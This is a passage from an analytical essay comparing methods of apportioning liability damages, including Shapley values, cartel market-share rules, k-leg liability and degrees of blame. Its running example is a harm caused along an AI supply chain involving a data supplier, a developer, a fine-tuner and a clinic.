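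One-step percentages have a similar problem. The jury found the fine-tuner 30% responsible, but its bill of 36 is 60% of the last 60, the only part of the damages its fault contributed to. The weighted Shapley value applies the 30% to that part alone, so the fine-tuner pays 18.

With a share above 50%, the fine-tuner would pay more than the 60 its fault added, as the car maker does in the guardrail case. At 60%, it would owe 72, compared with 36 under the weighted Shapley value.

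The best argument for one-step percentages is that the court doesn't need the figures of 12 and 60, which may be little better than guesses. A jury may also have set the fine-tuner's percentage low because its fault mattered only for part of the harm. Using that percentage as a weight would then count causation twice, so the court would have to ask the jury to assess blame alone.

### Market shares in a price cartel

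In cartel law, the EU's 2014 directive on antitrust damages makes cartel members jointly and severally liable to the victims and requires each to contribute according to its "relative responsibility for the harm caused". (American federal antitrust law allows no contribution between defendants.) The directive leaves the criteria to national law, giving turnover, market share and role in the cartel as examples, and lawyers have often proposed using market shares. Portugal, for example, divides liability by average sales during the cartel, according to *Simple Voting Games and Cartel Damage Proportioning* (Napel and Welter, 2021).

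Napel and Welter, who interpret responsibility as causal, compare such rules with the Shapley value in an example with three firms. Firms 1 and 2 make close substitutes, while firm 3's product is more distinct. A cartel of all three raises the price of firm 1's product by 37.5. Collusion between only firms 1 and 2 would have raised it by 28.2, between only firms 1 and 3 by 1.7, and between only firms 2 and 3 by 0.7. A customer who bought ten units from firm 1 therefore loses 375, mostly because firms 1 and 2 stopped competing.

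| Basis of division | Firm 1 | Firm 2 | Firm 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley value | 46.0% | 44.7% | 9.3% |
| Equal division | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% |
| Revenue under competition | 29.7% | 39.1% | 31.2% |
| Sales during the cartel | 14.8% | 38.3% | 47.0% |
| Profits during the cartel | 16.3% | 46.2% | 37.6% |

Dividing the damages by revenue under competition comes closest to the Shapley shares, but firm 3 would still pay about 117 of the 375 instead of 35. Firm 3 has a large market and low costs, neither of which had much to do with this customer's loss.

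Napel and Welter (2022), in *Relative Responsibility for Cartel Damages*, prove that firms can bear unequal responsibility even when they differ only in which variety of a product they sell. In their linear model with four such firms, every market-share rule charges each firm 25%, but a firm's Shapley share of its own customers' losses is between 25% and 50%. These differences cancel out if all the firms' customers sue. By the same reasoning, equal size would be a poor reason to charge a developer and a fine-tuner equally for one patient's injury.

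The ordinary Shapley value does not account for special roles in the cartel, so Napel and Welter use Kalai and Samet's weights. Under the directive, a firm that receives immunity for reporting the cartel normally owes compensation only to its own customers and suppliers. Napel and Welter would therefore give it a weight of zero for other victims' losses. In the example, if firm 2 had immunity, firm 1's share would rise to about 87% and firm 3's to 13%. A ringleader would have a weight above 1. Doubling firm 1's weight, for instance, would raise its share from 46% to about 62%. The law does not specify a ringleader's weight, so Napel and Welter suggest looking at earlier fines to set it.

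They also propose a shortcut for courts that can't estimate every price. The court only classifies the price increase from each possible smaller cartel as large or small, then computes the Shapley value from those classifications. In the example, only groups containing both firms 1 and 2 cause a large increase, so the shares are 50%, 50% and 0%. These differ from the full Shapley shares by a total of 18.6 percentage points across the three firms, compared with 43.8 for shares based on revenue under competition.

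Napel and Welter also tested the shortcut in simulated four-firm markets where the firms differed in market size, costs or customers' responses to prices. They measured error by adding up each firm's overpayment or underpayment and dividing by the total damages. The shortcut's error stayed below 20%, while every market-share rule did much worse in some markets. In a few markets, though, the shortcut did worse than all the market-share rules. These simulations used the best possible classification, which a court would not know. With the second- or third-best, the limit on the shortcut's error rose to 25%.

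In the clinic case, the shortcut depends heavily on what counts as large:

- If any damage counts, the clinic pays the whole 120, because its fault alone is enough.
- If damage counts from 60 upwards, the developer and the clinic pay 60 each.
- If only the full 120 counts, each company pays 30.

The ordinary Shapley value combines these three answers. It applies the first to the initial 12 of damage, the second to the next 48 and the third to the last 60, which gives the earlier bills of 15, 39, 15 and 51. So the shortcut works best when the damage jumps from almost nothing to almost its full amount, as it nearly does in the cartel.

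### Following the order of the supply chain

Another group of rules changes the orders of arrival instead of the damage figures. In 1992, Ulrich Faigle and Walter Kern proposed a version of the Shapley value in which each player can arrive only after the players it depends on, and all orders that meet this condition are equally likely.

If we treat the clinic case as a strict chain from the supplier to the clinic, only one order is possible. The clinic comes last and adds 120, so it pays everything. The result is the same if the supplier and the developer can arrive in either order before the fine-tuner, with the clinic still last. The figures of 12 and 60 are never used, because the clinic always arrives after the other three.

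This would revive the discredited last-clear-chance rule. Reversing the chain doesn't help, because the fine-tuner would then pay nothing, although its filter would have prevented half the damage. If the clinic arrives first, followed by the fine-tuner, the developer and the supplier, they pay 12, 0, 48 and 60 respectively.

Precedence makes more sense for valuing training data, which is what the Priority-Aware Shapley Value is for. Lee and colleagues combine Faigle and Kern's restriction with individual weights. Like Kalai and Samet, they build each order from the end, but they choose only among the players that don't have to come before anyone still unplaced. Each possible order has a probability proportional to the product, over all steps, of

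weight of the player chosen × number of candidates / total weight of the candidates.

The number of candidates affects how likely each order is. Suppose A must come before B, while C can come anywhere, so the possible orders are ABC, ACB and CAB. With equal weights, leaving out the number of candidates would give these orders probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4. Including it makes them equally likely, as Faigle and Kern require. If C's weight is 2 and the other weights are 1, including it gives probabilities of 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6.

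Lee and colleagues prove that, among rules that build their orders step by step in this general way, theirs is the only one in which the candidates' chances at each step are proportional to their weights and equal weights make all permitted orders equally likely. When the players fall into ranked classes, the rule reduces to Kalai and Samet's. Weights can't override the required order, however extreme they are, so no choice of weights would lower the clinic's bill of 120.

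Their main experiment valued 800 training images from eight providers. One provider copied others' images, and another copied them with random labels. With handwritten digits, the ordinary Shapley value gave the copier too much credit, while the version with precedence could give it a negative value. Increasing the copier's weight lowered its value further.

Copying doesn't require special orderings of the companies in a liability case. Suppose supplier B carelessly resells supplier A's contaminated records. If A had been careful, B would have resold clean records and caused no damage. A's records would still have caused the full damage if B had been careful. A therefore already bears all the damages when the baseline is reasonable care.

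The most useful part of this work for courts is probably its sensitivity analysis, which Lee and colleagues call priority sweeping. They vary one player's weight, hold the others fixed and see how that player's value changes. In a model that predicted people's incomes from 12 characteristics, increasing a characteristic's own weight lowered its value for age, sex and race, raised it for occupation and hardly changed it for the rest. They also altered the required order one link at a time. Most changes had little effect, but a few had a large one.

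A similar test of the Kalai-Samet weights in the clinic case gives these bills (in thousands of dollars):

| Company (weight) | Weight halved | Weight unchanged | Weight doubled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supplier (1) | 3.2 | 6 | 10.9 |
| Developer (2) | 16.3 | 28 | 44 |
| Fine-tuner (3) | 10.6 | 18 | 27.7 |
| Clinic (4) | 51 | 68 | 84.7 |

Each row changes only one company's weight. Doubling the clinic's weight adds about $17,000 to its bill, while doubling the supplier's adds about $5,000 to the supplier's. A judge with limited time should therefore spend more of it assessing the clinic's degree of fault.

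### Measuring each component against its specification

*Causal Liability in Autonomous Systems* starts from the engineering instead. Aryan and colleagues propose *k-leg liability*, which they want manufacturers and their suppliers to write into contracts. It has four steps:

1. Find every smallest set of at most k components whose replacement by components that meet their specifications would have prevented the failure.
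2. For each component in such a set, repair all the others and measure how far the system still is from safety.
3. Average these distances over all the sets that contain the component.
4. Scale the averages so that the shares add up to 100%.

In the earlier example of the braking car, repairing only the speedometer leaves the force at 262, 12 above the failure threshold of 250. Repairing only the radar leaves it 47.5 above the threshold, and repairing both prevents the failure. Each component's share is based on the excess that remains when only the other is repaired. This is 47.5 for the speedometer and 12 for the radar, which gives shares of about 80% and 20%. The braking controller is also faulty, but its share is zero because it isn't in any smallest set.

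If we treat the excess force as the damage, the Shapley value assigns about 69% to the speedometer, 23% to the radar and 8% to the controller. The controller pays something because its fault made the braking harder, although correcting it wasn't needed to bring the force below 250. The Shapley shares seem fairer if harder braking injures people more seriously, but the k-leg shares are easier to defend if the only question is whether the car failed.

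The limit k keeps the calculation manageable. For a fixed k, the work grows roughly as the number of components to the power k + 1, whereas the number of groups in the Shapley calculation doubles with each added component. Aryan and colleagues prove that raising k further changes nothing once k reaches the size of the largest of these smallest sets. If a crash requires two separate three-component systems to fail, for example, repairing either system is enough, so k need not exceed 3. They also prove that a component outside all of these sets is assigned no share of the damages.

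Aryan and colleagues compared the method with Shapley values in random linear systems of 5 to 14 components, with 1,000 systems for each size and each k from 1 to 3. The two methods usually agreed exactly. A gap counted as large when the absolute differences between the shares added up to more than 0.4, out of a possible 2. With k = 3, large gaps occurred in at most 7.3% of the systems of each size. With k = 2, they occurred in up to 18.3%. Aryan and colleagues call these percentages p-values and conclude that the methods don't differ significantly, but the percentages are only frequencies of large gaps. They also come from randomly generated systems, so they don't show how often the methods would agree on a language model.

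The clinic case shows how much k-leg liability depends on the definition of failure. If any injury counts as failure, only repairing the clinic's review would have prevented it, so the clinic pays everything. If only damage above 80 counts, correcting any one of the four faults would have prevented it, and each company pays 30. A car maker and its suppliers can set the threshold in advance by contract, but a court would have to choose one after seeing the injury.

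K-leg liability can divide damages for overdetermined harm if k is large enough. When either of two contaminated datasets would have been enough to cause the harm, the two suppliers form the smallest set and pay half each. With k = 1, the method identifies no cause and assigns no shares. It also needs a separate test for pre-emption. Without one, it would charge both vendors in the case of the two tools that would each have erased the same database, although Aryan and colleagues say other definitions of causation could replace theirs. The method has no weights, so a supplier that concealed a defect pays the same as one that made an honest mistake.

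### Degrees of blame and responsibility

Friedenberg and Halpern's account of group blame, described earlier with the fishermen, offers another way to include the cost of precautions. It multiplies the reduction in risk that different conduct would have achieved by

(N − extra cost) / N,

where N is a number that determines how much cost excuses. In the clinic case, suppose the human review would have cost $50,000 and the fine-tuner's filter $500. If N is $100,000, the cost of the review halves the blame for omitting it, while the cost of the filter reduces blame by only 0.5%. If N is $1 million, the reductions are 5% and 0.05%. The theory doesn't determine N, so a court would still have to choose it.

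Dividing damages by Friedenberg and Halpern's measure of blame would also require choosing whose beliefs to use. In their example, a committee of seven rejects a bill everyone wants to pass, because five members vote no. One of the five thinks each of the others had a 60% chance of voting yes. Under that member's beliefs, the group's blame is 0.390 and the member's own is 0.073. Another member has the same beliefs but would lose less by switching votes, so the group's blame is still 0.390 but the member's own is 0.120. A third thinks the chance was 40%, which makes the group's blame 0.560 and the member's own 0.125.

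If each company's share came from its own beliefs, the shares wouldn't divide any common total. A court could use one set of reasonable beliefs for everyone, and the Shapley value would then divide the group's blame exactly. But a group blame of 0.390 would cover only 46.8 of the 120, so the court would have to scale up the shares to reach 120. Friedenberg and Halpern don't present blame as a complete theory of damages. They think other considerations apply when one defendant has to pay in full, but that blame is likely to matter when that defendant seeks contribution from the others.

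Hana Chockler and Joseph Halpern's degree of responsibility, used in the earlier voting example, is simpler. It depends only on how many other changes are needed before a party's conduct decides the outcome. In the salmon pond, firm 1's chemical was necessary, so its degree is 1. Firm 2's chemical becomes necessary only if we remove firm 3's, and vice versa, so each has a degree of 1/2. Scaling these degrees to add up to 1 gives shares of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4, while the Shapley value gives 2/3, 1/6 and 1/6.

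Unlike the Shapley value, these degrees rest on a test of actual causation, so they can exclude a pre-empted fault. But they apply to outcomes that either happen or don't. In the clinic case, all four companies have a degree of 1 and pay equally if the outcome is defined as the full damage of 120, but only the clinic pays if it is defined as any injury at all. A court could avoid this choice by rescaling the degrees separately for each part of the damage, but in the clinic case that gives the same shares as the ordinary Shapley value.

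### Losses that spread through a network

*Efficient liability assignment under shock propagation* is about which liability rule makes companies pass on a disruption with the smallest total loss. In its model, a shock forces one company to cancel a contract. The affected customer must then cancel one of its own contracts, and so on until the disruption reaches an end consumer. Each cancellation causes a loss, and each company chooses which contract to cancel.

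Charging companies only for the immediate loss they cause can lead them to choose actions with much larger total losses. Suppose the first company can cancel either of two contracts. Cancelling one costs its customer slightly more than 1 and ends the disruption, while cancelling the other costs the next company exactly 1 and starts a long series of further losses. It would choose the second because it would be charged slightly less, however large the total loss became.

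The paper therefore sets four conditions. The companies' own choices must lead to the cheapest path, and the shares may depend only on losses that actually occurred. No pair of companies may gain from one of them deviating, and the choice of currency must not affect how the loss is divided. The only rules that satisfy all four conditions charge each company a fixed percentage of the total loss, whichever path the disruption takes. If a developer can cut off either of two fine-tuners, each with its own customer, the paper proposes charging the developer 50% and each fine-tuner 25%, so the fine-tuner that kept its service pays as much as the one that lost it.

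This resembles mutual insurance, which the companies could reasonably agree to in advance. It doesn't divide liability for fault, because a company with no part in the harm still pays. The proof also assumes that a disruption can bypass every company between the first one and the end consumers. The clinic's supply chain doesn't meet that assumption, because everything passes through the fine-tuner. To use the rule, the companies would need several possible paths, a map of them and an agreement on the percentages before anything went wrong.

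### The rules side by side

| Rule | What the court needs to know | Hard cases it handles | Hard cases it handles badly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal division | Who is liable | Missing damage figures; overdetermined harm | Harm that only some companies caused; unequal blame |
| One-step percentages | Each company's percentage | Unequal blame; overdetermined harm | Harm that only some companies caused |
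| Market shares | Sales, revenue or profits | Missing damage figures | Any case where size and causation differ |
| Ordinary Shapley value | Damage for every group | Harm that only some companies caused; overdetermined harm | Unequal blame; pre-emption |
| Weighted Shapley value | Damage for every group; weights | Unequal blame for jointly necessary faults | Unequal blame for overdetermined harm; pre-emption |
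| Priority-Aware Shapley Value | Order of dependence; weights; damage for the permitted groups | Value of copied training data | Strict supply chains, where the last company pays everything |
| K-leg liability | Specifications; a system to test; a threshold for failure | Many components with few interactions; overdetermined harm | Unequal blame; harm that varies in severity; pre-emption |
| Group blame | Beliefs; costs of coordination; the value of N | Harm that no one could have prevented alone | Dividing a fixed sum without rescaling |
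| Degree of responsibility | A causal model; one yes-or-no outcome | Overdetermined harm; pre-emption | Harm that varies in severity; unequal blame |
| Fixed shares for spreading losses | A network map; percentages agreed in advance | Choosing the cheapest path for a disruption | Liability based on fault; chains with a bottleneck |
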